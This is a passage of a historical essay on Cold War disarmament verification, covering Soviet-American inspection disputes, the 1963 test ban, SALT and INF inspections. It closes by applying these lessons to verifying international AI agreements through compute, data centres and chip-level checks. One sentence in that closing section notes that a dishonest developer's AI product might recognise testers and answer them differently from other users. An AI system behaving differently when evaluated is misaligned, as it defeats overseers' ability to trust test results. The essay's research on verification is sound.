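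Holloway also found evidence that Moscow cared how its position looked. On 12 October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, another of Stalin's closest associates. He complained of the delegation's "passive defense" and warned that the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Ten days later Molotov suggested adding a control body to the Soviet proposals, because the Americans were attacking them for omitting control. Stalin agreed within two days, commenting only that inspection of arms reductions should be separate from inspection of atomic energy, because the first would be temporary and the second permanent.

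This suggests that the Soviet government first took up inspection to answer criticism. Holloway thinks Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, which meant criticising the Baruch Plan while offering a coherent alternative. Some forty years later Gromyko, who had led the Soviet side of the talks, said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. By then it was easy to call the failure of the talks inevitable, but Gromyko's verdict does fit the Soviet crash programme to build a bomb, which was under way during the talks.

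### The balance in 1961 and 1962

By 1961 both governments could deliver nuclear weapons, but the United States had far more that could reach its rival's territory. Bloomfield and colleagues compiled the comparison below from unclassified estimates, many of them published by the Defense Department. They counted only operational weapons and did not adjust for accuracy, reliability or warhead size.

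| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Medium- and long-range bombers | Commanding Western lead throughout 1956 to 1962 | Well behind |
| Intercontinental missiles | Atlas and Titan, joined by the first 20 Minutemen in December 1962 | Possibly ahead in late 1959 and early 1960, then behind |
| Medium-range missiles | Fewer, because Washington relied on longer-range weapons | Series production from 1957 or 1958, able to hit Western Europe |
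| Submarine missiles | 16 in November 1960 and 144 about two years later, fired from underwater | Short-range missiles, fired from the surface |
| Armed forces | About 2.6 million, not counting civilians | 3 million in mid-1961, when the Berlin crisis interrupted further cuts |

Even in late 1959, when Moscow may have had more intercontinental missiles on launchers, American bombers could deliver far more than the whole Soviet force could send against North America. Zorin's claim in November 1961 that the Soviet Union led in delivery vehicles was therefore wrong for the weapons that threatened the two powers directly, though it had some basis for missiles aimed at Europe. Moscow could still inflict terrible damage on the United States, and its threat to Western Europe gave it further protection. In 1961 Khrushchev told an American journalist that Britain, France and Italy were in effect hostages.

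Military interest again explains much of what followed. The American Outline would have cut every type of weapon by the same percentage, preserving the American lead for six years. The Soviet draft would have abolished the weapons in which the United States led, as well as American bases abroad. Bloomfield and colleagues think the small number of Soviet intercontinental missiles clearly gave Moscow an interest in the Gromyko umbrella, since an equal limit would have required the Americans to give up more missiles.

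Other Soviet choices are hard to explain if the government cared only about removing American missiles early. The Soviet draft would have abolished all submarines, the only class of naval weapon in which the Soviet Union outnumbered the United States. Its troop ceilings would have cut the Soviet army by a larger percentage than the American one. And when Khrushchev met McCloy in July 1961, he offered to start with ground forces and let both sides keep their missiles for a while, if the Americans preferred.

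### What secrecy protected

The Soviet Union had two things to hide about its long-range missiles: where they were and how few it had.

A state with 200 missiles could expect to destroy all of its rival's 20 if it knew where they were, but none that it could not locate. If the rival knew the positions of all 200 and attacked with its 20, at least 180 would survive. A small force therefore depends on secrecy for the protection that a large force gets from its numbers.

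The number of Soviet missiles was a political secret. Soviet leaders boasted of their missiles, and Bloomfield and colleagues find that when Western governments exaggerated Soviet power, Moscow did not object and even seemed to encourage them. Khrushchev told McCloy with evident satisfaction that Kennedy had called the two powers' forces equal. Inspectors who counted missiles would have shown that they were not. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that Soviet leaders could perhaps tolerate American officials secretly knowing the real numbers, but found it harder to accept Washington publishing them. They think this publicity, together with the rapid American build-up, probably contributed to the decision to put missiles in Cuba.

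Secrecy also helped to create the large American force that made the small Soviet one so vulnerable. American officials who could not see the Soviet forces feared a gap in bombers and then a gap in missiles. Neither gap existed, but the fear drove the United States to build more weapons.

### Khrushchev and McCloy

Khrushchev hosted McCloy in the Caucasus on 26 and 27 July 1961, as the Berlin crisis worsened. Soviet officials kept the minutes, which may be biased toward their own side, but they record a private argument.

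*Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), the first day's minutes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, shows Khrushchev objecting to inspectors who would roam the country to check a nuclear test ban. He said they would give the American general staff what it had long sought, and compared them to the U-2 flights. He took a softer line on general disarmament. Soviet negotiators had been accused of wanting states to disarm first and check afterwards, but Khrushchev said this could not be done because it would put those who really wanted to disarm in a difficult position.

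McCloy repeated Stassen's point that nobody could tell what a state had left without knowing what it had started with. Khrushchev replied that nobody could find every hidden bomb, but that the bombs would not matter once states had destroyed their missiles and aircraft. McCloy objected that a state could also hide missiles in a forest or under a mountain, or demolish three factories and build three new ones elsewhere.

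The next morning Khrushchev was angry about Kennedy's speech asking for more money for the armed forces. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), he still explained that each stage of disarmament should have its own control, and that nobody should look into what the next stage would cover. He said that control set up everywhere before any disarmament would be "nothing other than intelligence".

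He then gave a reason that Soviet delegates rarely stated in public, which was that seeing what the Soviet Union had might give the Americans a motive to abandon disarmament. The English translation is garbled here, so it is unclear what he expected them to see. He may have meant that they would find fewer Soviet weapons than they had feared and decide they didn't need a treaty, or that they would find their own position weaker than they had thought and want to build more. The first reading fits the actual balance much better. On either reading, he feared that letting the Americans look first would end the bargain before the Soviet Union had received anything.

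Khrushchev was ready to admit inspectors to railway junctions, main roads, ports and airfields to guard against surprise attack. But he would not let them near missiles or launch pads as long as the United States kept bases abroad, because missiles and nuclear weapons were now the main Soviet arms and bombers, he said, were becoming obsolete.

This is good evidence for the second explanation. If Khrushchev had objected to foreign inspectors on principle, he would have refused them at the railway junctions as well. He refused inspection of the weapons that were few, important and easy to destroy once an enemy knew where they were. He was also bargaining, and offered to reconsider if the Americans gave up their bases, so the two minutes do not show how firm his refusal was.

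### Plans for an audience

Bloomfield and colleagues also judged the Soviet plan to be mainly propaganda, even after the amendments of 1962. They had no access to Soviet officials or archives and admitted that they were making educated guesses. Their best evidence is how carelessly the Soviet government drafted the plan, sometimes to its own disadvantage:

- The draft counted civilian employees as part of the armed forces, which would have raised the American total from 2.6 million to 3.6 million. A ceiling of 1.7 million would then have required a cut of more than half. Zorin nevertheless told the negotiators that the American cut would be about 35 per cent, which is right only without the civilians.
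- If smaller allies had reduced their forces by the same percentages as the great powers, the Warsaw Pact would have lost a larger share of its troops than NATO.
- The first stage left military transport aircraft, as well as airliners, that could have carried the remaining nuclear weapons.

A government that expected to carry out the plan would probably have noticed these problems. But the Soviet government may have left them for the negotiators to settle, as the Americans did with many details of their Outline.

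American officials paid as much attention to public opinion. Before the September 1961 talks, the State Department told its negotiators that resuming talks would help maintain "our posture of reasonableness", according to the editors of McCloy and Dean's telegram. The telegram and Meyers's 1952 report gave public opinion similar weight.

However, some officials worked for an agreement even when it put them at some disadvantage. McCloy told Khrushchev that he had pressed the American military and the Atomic Energy Commission to improve the American offer on a test ban, and had then persuaded allies to support it. Khrushchev answered that after years of negotiation he could see that the Americans were playing with him and did not want an agreement. Each side therefore suspected the other of insincerity, and each had critics who thought it was insincere too. The Soviet concessions of May 1955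 and the American retreat that September also cast doubt on the idea that only Moscow negotiated for show.

Propaganda explains why both governments kept presenting complete programmes that they had little hope of carrying out, and why they left out so many numbers. It does less to explain why each side preferred its order. If Soviet leaders had been sure that no treaty would follow, they could have safely accepted inspection of retained arms and deprived Washington of its best argument. They refused for years, in private as well as in public, probably because they thought the Americans might hold them to the concession or that it might reappear in a smaller agreement such as a test ban.

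### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) turned the fear that Khrushchev described into a general theory in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They argue that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states fail to limit arms, because a state can let in enough inspectors to make cheating visible. But inspectors may also learn things that would help in a war. An agreement therefore needs inspection that reveals enough to deter cheating (their "transparency requirement") but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it has learned (their "security requirement").

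In their model one state may arm in secret and the other watches it. The arming state keeps the agreement if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that inspectors detect an attempt to arm in a given period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, and k is the cost of the attempt. S is the value the agreement saves both states by avoiding conflict and an arms race, and so the most the watching state could offer as a reward. G is how much better off the arming state would be with its new weapons than if it were caught and punished, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The left side is a cheating state's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

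Suppose δ is 0.9, λ and k are both 0.1, and S is 1. If the new weapons are worth 3 to the cheat, inspectors need about a 10 per cent chance of catching the cheat in each period. If the weapons are worth 6, inspectors need about a 43 per cent chance. The model thus supports Wiesner's argument that deeper cuts need closer inspection.

The security requirement sets a maximum. As τ rises, the watching state learns more about bases, weak points and other weapons, so an attack or a new build-up becomes more attractive to it. If deterring cheating takes a 40 per cent chance of detection and inspection becomes dangerous above 60 per cent, the states can agree on any level in between. If deterrence takes 60 per cent and the danger begins at 40, no level of inspection will meet both requirements. The range is narrower for weapons that are small, quick to build or similar to civilian goods, and for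 states that keep many other secrets near the weapons. A country with a free press and privately owned factories has less to lose from the same visit than one whose government conceals most of its affairs. The United States and the Soviet Union differed in roughly this way in 1961.

The American plan of 1962 needed less inspection to deter cheating than the original Soviet plan did, but it would have exposed missiles that each side was still allowed to keep. The Soviet plan left no lawful missiles to expose, but it needed a very thorough search.

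Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that Americans saw the same danger to their own side. A 1951 CIA report on disarmament proposals said that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". It recommended limiting inspection to protect American information, although only inspection could assure Soviet compliance. American officials were considering such limits in the same months that they were designing a programme of full disclosure.

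Democracies also hid weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspection of its war stocks because some had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Ministers feared that if France learned how little Britain had, it would stop relying on the British promise to defend it against Germany. Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, obstructed inspections in the 1990s and afterwards, although Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that he feared the inspectors would help the United States overthrow him, since they wanted to enter his palaces and question staff of the office that ran his personal security. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons. A state that refuses inspectors may therefore be cheating, or it may be complying but weak.

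### Objections to the theory

Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, arguing that legislators and generals who distrusted any agreement demanded more inspection than the other side would accept. Coe and Vaynman answer that these opponents would be easy to satisfy if inspection were safe, so the trade-off between verification and security is the more basic cause. Their argument holds only if the opponents would have accepted good inspection. Some may have demanded intrusive inspection because they expected the other side to refuse.

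James Cameron (2018) and John Maurer (2018) stress that American leaders valued nuclear superiority and preferred limits on the weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state that wants superiority should still want it at the lowest cost, which an agreement could provide. This reply is weaker for 1961 and 1962, when the American lead was growing quickly. An agreement that fixed the balance in 1961 would have left Washington with a smaller lead than a few more years of building. In the theory, the other side would compensate the leading state for stopping, perhaps with concessions on another dispute. Khrushchev was offering no such concessions over Berlin and was demanding some himself.

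A third objection is that an impartial body could report only whether a state had kept to the agreement and keep everything else to itself. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would remove the trade-off if both sides trusted the inspectors. The International Disarmament Organization might have done this, but Khrushchev told McCloy that he could not trust Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN secretary-general, or anyone else who might act as master in the Soviet Union and serve the Western powers. His reason was that he thought the UN operation in the Congo had favoured the West.

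The theory also assumes that governments judge the danger of inspection correctly. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet political leaders concluded in the 1980s that their generals had resisted inspection largely to conceal waste and incompetence. If officers had similar motives in 1961, some Soviet secrecy protected their careers. Vaynman's later book gives domestic politics a larger role. According to the New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), it argues that uncertainty caused by changes of leader or social unrest can make agreements possible.

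In Coe and Vaynman's original model, an agreement has a single level of inspection, which both states must be willing to accept, and there are no stages. They show in their online appendix that the main results hold when both states can arm, but the dispute of 1946 to 1962 was also about timing. Even a state that would accept full inspection in return for full limits may refuse to allow the inspection first.

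### Dividing the exchange into slices

This example uses invented numbers. A closed state values full limits on both sides at 10 and the secrets it would lose to full inspection at 8, so a completed exchange is worth 2 to it. But it thinks there is only an even chance that the other side will carry out the limits after inspecting.

If the closed state opens everything first, it pays 8 for certain and has half a chance of receiving 10:

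−8 + 0.5 × 10 = −3

The side asked to open everything first refuses, although it would gain from the completed exchange. It would agree only if it thought the other side was at least 80 per cent likely to deliver.

Now divide the exchange into ten equal slices. Each slice of inspection costs 0.8 and each slice of limits is worth 1, so a completed slice is worth 0.2. Suppose that the first slice shows whether the other side means to deliver. If it does not, the closed state stops and has lost 0.8. If it does, the closed state receives its first 1 and goes on to gain 0.2 from each of the nine remaining slices:

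−0.8 + 0.5 × (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 0.6

The closed state now accepts because it can find out the truth for 0.8 instead of 8, though its opinion of the other side has not changed.

This works only if the secrets also divide into ten. Suppose the first visit reveals secrets worth 5, perhaps because it shows how few missiles the state has. The other nine slices then cost 3 in total, and starting is worth

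−5 + 0.5 × (10 − 3) = −1.5

The state refuses again. With these numbers, it will start only if it loses no more than 2 from the first slice, which is a quarter of the value of all its secrets.

| Secrets revealed in the first slice | Value of starting | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | Accept |
| 2 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 5 | −1.5 | Refuse |
| 8 (everything) | −3 | Refuse |

Khrushchev's remark about a first look raises a further difficulty, because the example assumes that what the inspectors see does not change the other side's intentions. If the closed state thinks that even a small disclosure would reduce the chance of delivery from one half to one fifth, it refuses, because ten equal slices are then worth −0.8 + 0.2 × 2.8, or −0.24.

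The American zones were meant to divide inspection in this way, and they would have worked best for a state with many weapons spread over many places. The Soviet Union could have opened an army of more than two million men to inspection a tenth at a time without revealing much about the rest. But the first zone could have exposed much of a small missile force, and a state could not disclose its total number of missiles in parts. The proposal was therefore least useful for the weapons that Khrushchev had refused to let anyone see.

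## How later agreements got round the dispute

The two powers never signed either of the 1962 drafts, or any other staged plan for general and complete disarmament. The Geneva committee kept the subject on its agenda, but each agreement that followed dealt with one activity or a few kinds of weapon. The negotiators either chose limits they could check from outside or waited until Moscow was willing to admit inspectors.

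### A first stage without the others

On 8 July 1963 President Kennedy's senior advisers met to discuss how to answer Gromyko's offer of a small retained missile force. Foster's disarmament agency had prepared two new proposals, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, July 8, among Meeting of Committee of Principals*. A separable first stage would have cut strategic delivery vehicles by 50 or 75 per cent and would not have depended on any later stage. The "Gradual Approach" was more modest.

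A separable stage would have needed no transition decision, because there was no next stage to move to. But each government would have had to judge the balance after the first cut as if it might be permanent. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, objected that the United States would give up much of its nuclear superiority while the Soviet Union kept its stronger conventional forces. He was willing to consider cutting everything by 50 per cent, but he rejected cutting strategic weapons by 50 per cent and conventional weapons by only 30 per cent.

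The advisers also disagreed about how to check the weapons each side kept. Foster's 75 per cent plan allowed for checks on them, while his 50 per cent plan relied on American intelligence and on inspection of factories and destroyed weapons. John McCone, the director of the CIA, said intelligence was not accurate enough for this. His agency knew nothing about whether Soviet launchers could be reloaded and little about the missile factories. If its estimates differed from the Soviet declarations, it would have to reveal some of its methods to settle the difference. Foster answered that the government had relied on intelligence when building up its forces, so it could do the same when reducing them. McNamara replied that the build-up had included a safety margin of 100 per cent.

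Wiesner took a middle position. He thought inspecting factories and destroyed weapons might be enough for a 30 per cent cut, and possibly for 50 per cent, but not for much deeper cuts. He did not think a 15 per cent difference in either side's missiles was very significant, but the same number of hidden missiles would be a larger share of a smaller force.

The president's science adviser was privately prepared to drop the main American condition for the first cut, because he thought satellites and other intelligence had improved enough to replace it. His suggestion came close to Zorin's 1961 position on retained arms. Those at the meeting did not adopt the idea. Rusk asked for instructions that would let the American envoy to Moscow say, if pressed, that the question of strategic weapons was under study. McNamara thought there was too much distrust for cuts of 75 per cent and wanted to spend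 more time on small, practicable measures.

### The test ban of 1963

The most promising small measure was a ban on nuclear tests. Other states could detect explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water from outside the testing country, but underground tests were harder to verify. Goodby, in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, recalls that instruments then could not reliably tell an explosion from an earthquake, and that a state might hide a small test by setting it off in a large cavern. The Western governments therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors each year.

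Moscow had withdrawn its earlier offer of three inspections a year, but on 19 December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev told Kennedy that he would accept two or three. Khrushchev believed Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that the Americans would settle for two to four. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten.

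| Date | Western figure for inspections a year | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the autumn of 1962 | 12 to 20 | None, after withdrawing an offer of 3 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| 15 July 1963 | None, for a ban that left out underground tests | None |

Besides the small gap between three inspections and seven, the two sides disagreed about what to settle first. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, described the impasse in a joint letter to Khrushchev, which the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) reproduces. Khrushchev thought the rest would be easy once they had agreed on the number. The Western leaders would not fix a number until they knew how inspectors would work, because an inspection might be worth much less if the host, rather than the inspectors, chose the route and the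 area. The Soviet side also had a reason to settle the number first, since it could have conceded one procedure after another and still faced a demand for seven.

Ten meetings in January 1963 did not settle the number of inspections. The delegations exchanged lists of seismic stations, and the Western side tried to get better inspections by accepting fewer of them, but the Soviet representatives would discuss only two or three. Politics also influenced the Western figure. Goodby writes that Kennedy thought the Senate would never approve so few inspections after the government had asked for twenty.

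Khrushchev's fear had not changed since his talks with McCloy. According to the State Department, the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, had reported in July 1962 that Khrushchev was "obsessed" with the idea that inspectors wanted to locate his missiles. A year later Khrushchev met the American envoy, Averell Harriman, and the British envoy, Lord Hailsham. In *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Harriman reported that Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections and compared Western assurances to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room to watch the cat, but Khrushchev said it would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. At the same meeting Khrushchev again offered to admit inspectors to railway junctions, ports and airfields, though not to missile bases.

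The three governments then agreed on a treaty that left out underground tests unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders, as the US State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* explains. They signed it on 5 August 1963, and it banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not provide for on-site inspections. NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty*, a summary by an American non-profit organisation, says the parties understood that each could check the others using its *national technical means*, the satellites and sensors that a state operates without entering another's territory.

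The negotiators of the 1963 test ban left out underground tests, the part that needed inspectors, so neither side had to go first. This made the ban much weaker. Khrushchev told Harriman that the powers had already tested enough to go on building weapons and that a test ban would not stop the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and carried out more of them after 1963 than before.

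Some governments later tried to extend the ban in the same way. ACDA, the American disarmament agency, recorded a proposal to prohibit underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75. Experts usually thought instruments could identify tests at that level without site visits. The United States did not comment on the proposal.

### Counting silos from orbit

Satellites let each side photograph the other's territory without the permission Eisenhower had sought under Open Skies. The United States recovered its first photographs from a spy satellite in August 1960, and the Soviet Union had its own spy satellites from 1962. By the time the two governments began talks on strategic weapons in 1969, each had been photographing the other's missile fields for years. The Americans thus had much of the inspection they had once demanded in advance, without the Soviet government having to grant it.

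The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. A five-year interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The Soviet Union could have about 1,600 on land and the United States 1,054, with separate limits for submarines. A treaty on anti-missile defences allowed each side two sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Both agreements left verification to national technical means, such as satellites, and forbade the parties to interfere with each other's satellites or use deliberate concealment against them.

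The negotiators counted launchers because satellites could see them. A silo is a deep, concrete-lined hole that takes months, heavy machinery and roads to build, and it cannot be moved afterwards. A satellite that passes over the site repeatedly will photograph the work long before the silo is ready. The American Inspection Study Group had recommended in 1962 that any agreement should cover fixed launch sites for much the same reason. Submarines also spend a long time in building yards, where satellites can photograph them. Satellites could not see spare missiles in a warehouse, and the interim agreement did not limit them.

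Warheads sit under a missile's nose cone inside a closed silo, so a silo whose missile carries one warhead looks the same from above as one whose missile carries three. A country with 1,000 silos could therefore go from 1,000 warheads to 3,000 without building another silo. The United States began putting multiple warheads on its missiles in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later.

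The old dispute returned where satellites could not check compliance. In 1970 the Americans proposed to ban missiles with several independently aimed warheads, on condition that inspectors could visit the sites. The Soviet side refused the inspectors and offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, which was the part that outsiders could have monitored from a distance. Neither offer led to an agreement, and by the time the silo limits took effect, the number of silos was becoming a poorer measure of either side's strength because one missile could carry several warheads.

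Secrecy had also become less valuable to Moscow. In 1961 the survival of its handful of missiles had depended on nobody knowing where they were. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more than a thousand silos, which an attacker could locate but could not easily destroy all at once, and a growing number of missile submarines. Satellites revealed the silos' positions with or without a treaty, so an agreement that relied on satellites gave away little more. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off was therefore weaker for satellites than it had been for inspectors on the ground.

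### Inspectors at the missile bases

On 8 December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the middle of 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021), in *The INF Treaty of 1987*, note that this was a very small part of the two arsenals.

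Many of these missiles travelled on lorries, so satellites alone would not have been enough and the two governments needed inspectors. This time the Soviet government agreed to them. At a conference in Stockholm in September 1986 it had accepted inspection of military manoeuvres on its territory, and in the missile talks it accepted visits to bases. Gorbachev wanted better relations and lower military spending, and Soviet leaders had come to doubt their generals' reasons for secrecy. Gorbachev also had a military reason to agree, because the treaty would remove the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which by NATO's estimate could reach Soviet targets in 15 to 20 minutes.

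Disclosure came shortly before reductions, and both sides disclosed at the same time. On the day they signed the INF Treaty, they exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bases, with numbers and locations. The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, and inspectors began checking the lists a month later. The Soviet Union destroyed its first missiles at the beginning of August, while the inspections were still going on.

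| Kind of inspection | What inspectors checked | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The declared numbers at every listed site except factories | Once, between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect |
| Elimination | The destruction of missiles and launchers | Throughout the elimination |
| Close-out | That a base no longer held banned missiles or supported them | Within 60 days of its planned closure |
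| Short-notice | Current and former listed sites, except factories | 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, 10 a year for the last five |
| Continuous | The gates of one missile plant in each country | Round the clock, for up to 13 years |

Each side could make up to 185 short-notice inspections over the 13 years. It could make up to 20 a year in the first three years, the number Western governments had first asked for in the test-ban talks and the Soviet government had thought outrageous at the time.

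The continuous inspection is the most surprising item, because Moscow accepted foreigners watching the output of a weapon it was allowed to keep, a practice Zorin had called espionage. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a lawful long-range missile with a very similar first stage. American inspectors at the gate could examine vehicles and containers large enough to hold an SS-20 to make sure that none was leaving.

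The INF Treaty's limit of zero made inspection easier to accept, because it left no lawful intermediate-range missiles for inspectors to expose. The Soviet draft of March 1962 had the same advantage, but it would have banned every delivery vehicle, so a few dozen hidden missiles could have decided a war. After 1987 each side still had thousands of long-range weapons, so a few dozen hidden SS-20s would have changed little. The treaty also banned production and flight tests, so a secret force would have become less reliable every year.

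Inspectors still had no right to search unlisted sites. The United States had proposed short-notice inspections of suspected sites anywhere, but withdrew the idea once the Soviet side showed that it might agree, partly because it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own sensitive plants. The treaty also let each side keep the warheads it took off its missiles.

The inspections ended in 2001, so neither government could send inspectors under the treaty when the American government publicly accused Russia in 2014 of developing a new banned missile. Russia denied it, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

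### Was politics the real obstacle?

A sceptic could say that none of these agreements depended on settling whether inspection or reductions should come first. The United States and Britain proposed a draft of the limited test ban on 27 August 1962. Moscow rejected it immediately, but accepted a treaty based on the same text eleven months later. Reagan proposed abolishing intermediate-range missiles in 1981, and the Soviet government refused until 1987. In both cases, agreement came after the politics had changed, on much the same proposal.

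Goodby, who worked on the test ban at the disarmament agency, attributes the 1963 treaty mainly to politics: the shock of the Cuban missile crisis, the split between Moscow and Beijing, Macmillan's persistence and Kennedy's personal interest. He also gives his old agency much of the credit, which calls for some caution, but he shows that most of the American government would have given the test ban a lower priority. The National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* describes the broader disarmament proposals of the 1950s and 1960s as largely non-negotiable, whatever their merits, because neither Washington nor Moscow would let diplomacy override its military plans.

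The strongest evidence for this view comes from 1991 and 1992, when the American and Russian presidents announced in turn that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or any arrangements for verification. In July 1963 Rusk had raised the possibility of the two powers doing this, with each reporting the steps it had taken, but neither side then trusted the other enough to try.

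Politics explains the timing of these agreements better than it explains their contents. In July 1963 Khrushchev, Kennedy and Macmillan all wanted a treaty and said they would prefer one that covered every kind of test, but they left out underground tests, the one kind they could not check from outside. Better relations did not persuade Khrushchev to admit inspectors or the Senate to do without them. Governments did not sign a ban on all nuclear tests until September 1996.

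## Transparency and limits in proposed AI agreements

In 1963 and 1972 governments avoided the dispute over inspection by limiting things that each side could check from outside the other's territory. Researchers who design agreements on advanced AI are looking for similar limits, and they also have to decide whether transparency measures or limits should come first. A *transparency measure* is any duty to disclose, report or admit inspectors that does not itself restrict what anyone may build. A *limit* restricts the training, deployment or computing power of AI systems.

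Developers train a large AI model on thousands of specialised chips. The chips process data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers then deploy the model by running copies of it on similar chips to answer users. All these chips are in data centres, and *compute* means both the chips and the processing they do. Researchers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations and often count chips in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia processor.

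### What states could disclose or limit

A government considering any of these measures would want to know whether other states could verify compliance from outside, what else inspectors would learn, and how much damage a state could do with whatever it left undeclared.

| Measure | Can outsiders check it? | What inspection could expose | Danger of an undeclared remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose chip holdings | Partly, from sales records | The size of secret state projects | A large model trained in secret |
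| Disclose data centres | Large ones, from satellites and power use | Targets for sabotage, and the models inside if inspectors enter | The same |
| Disclose test results | No | Test methods, dangerous abilities, perhaps the model | Others trust an unsafe model |
| Disclose incidents | Only if the effects spread | Security weaknesses | Others get no warning |
| Limit large training runs | The building is visible, the work inside is not | Code, data and weights | Small for a run just over the limit, large for a big hidden cluster |
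| Limit deployment | Public products only | User data and military uses | Secret use in cyberattacks or research |
| Limit chip stocks | Partly, because few companies make the chips | Supply contracts and state projects | Grows as training methods improve |

Data centres are the easiest of these to see. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually has a large footprint, its own electrical substation and a distinctive heat signature. One H100 uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. But satellites cannot show whether those chips are training a new model or running an old one, just as they could not show how many warheads were inside a missile silo.

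Test results are hard to check even if a state cooperates. Its rival has to be sure that the tested model is the one in use, and neither side wants to hand over its model or its tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests running the tests inside a sealed part of the chip, where only code approved by both sides can run and neither can see the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a determined government. They also note that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so a model could be dangerous even if a state honestly reports a good result.

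Buying access to a rival's public product is not enough to check how the rival deploys its AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that such checks would miss any secret use, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and give them different answers from other users.

### Checking declared data centres

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, divide verification into checks on declared and undeclared computing. For declared work, inspectors would confirm that the models and their outputs came from the code and data the state reported, and that they met the rules. For undeclared work, inspectors would confirm that known data centres had no unexplained activity and that no other centres existed. The working paper describes six ways, or layers, of gathering this evidence.

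| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside the chip | The chip records what it has run | Unsolved technical problems, and buyers may not trust the maker |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters measure power and other signals to check that the declared work adds up to the total | Needs separate trusted computers and ways to spot faked work |
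| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their accounts | Staff may lie well |
| Intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepts | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Each complete layer could in theory verify an agreement alone, so a cheat would have to defeat every layer in use. But a cheat would choose the weakest part of the system. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of detecting a false report from a known data centre and a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden one, a cheat would hide one, and the chance of detection would be 30 per cent.

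States could fairly soon use the three layers that rely on people. Baker and colleagues think that states could probably evade the three technical layers until engineers have made substantial progress. This implies that the first step is to build and test the inspection equipment before negotiating any limit that depends on it, a step that the plans of 1946 to 1962 mostly lacked. The American government started field tests under Project CLOUD GAP only after presenting its zonal scheme in Geneva.

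Scher and Thiergart are more willing to start without the equipment. They argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside, which would be enough to send answers to users but not to take part efficiently in a large training run spread over many groups. Inspectors would need to enter the building and examine the cables, but not to see any code.

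The idea fits Coe and Vaynman's requirement that inspection deter cheating without giving away too much. Other kinds of physical access fit it less well, because the inspected state would have to trust foreign staff in the same rooms as its most valuable models. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments already have the political will to allow this.

### Does sampling by zones carry over?

Sampling works well for declared data centres, though it is more useful to sample a centre's records over time than to sample territory. A centre would keep a register of everything its chips did. Inspectors would choose entries at random and rerun them on computers that both sides trusted. The method works on the same principle as Louis Sohn's plan of 1962, because the operator would have to complete the register before learning which entries the inspectors would pick.

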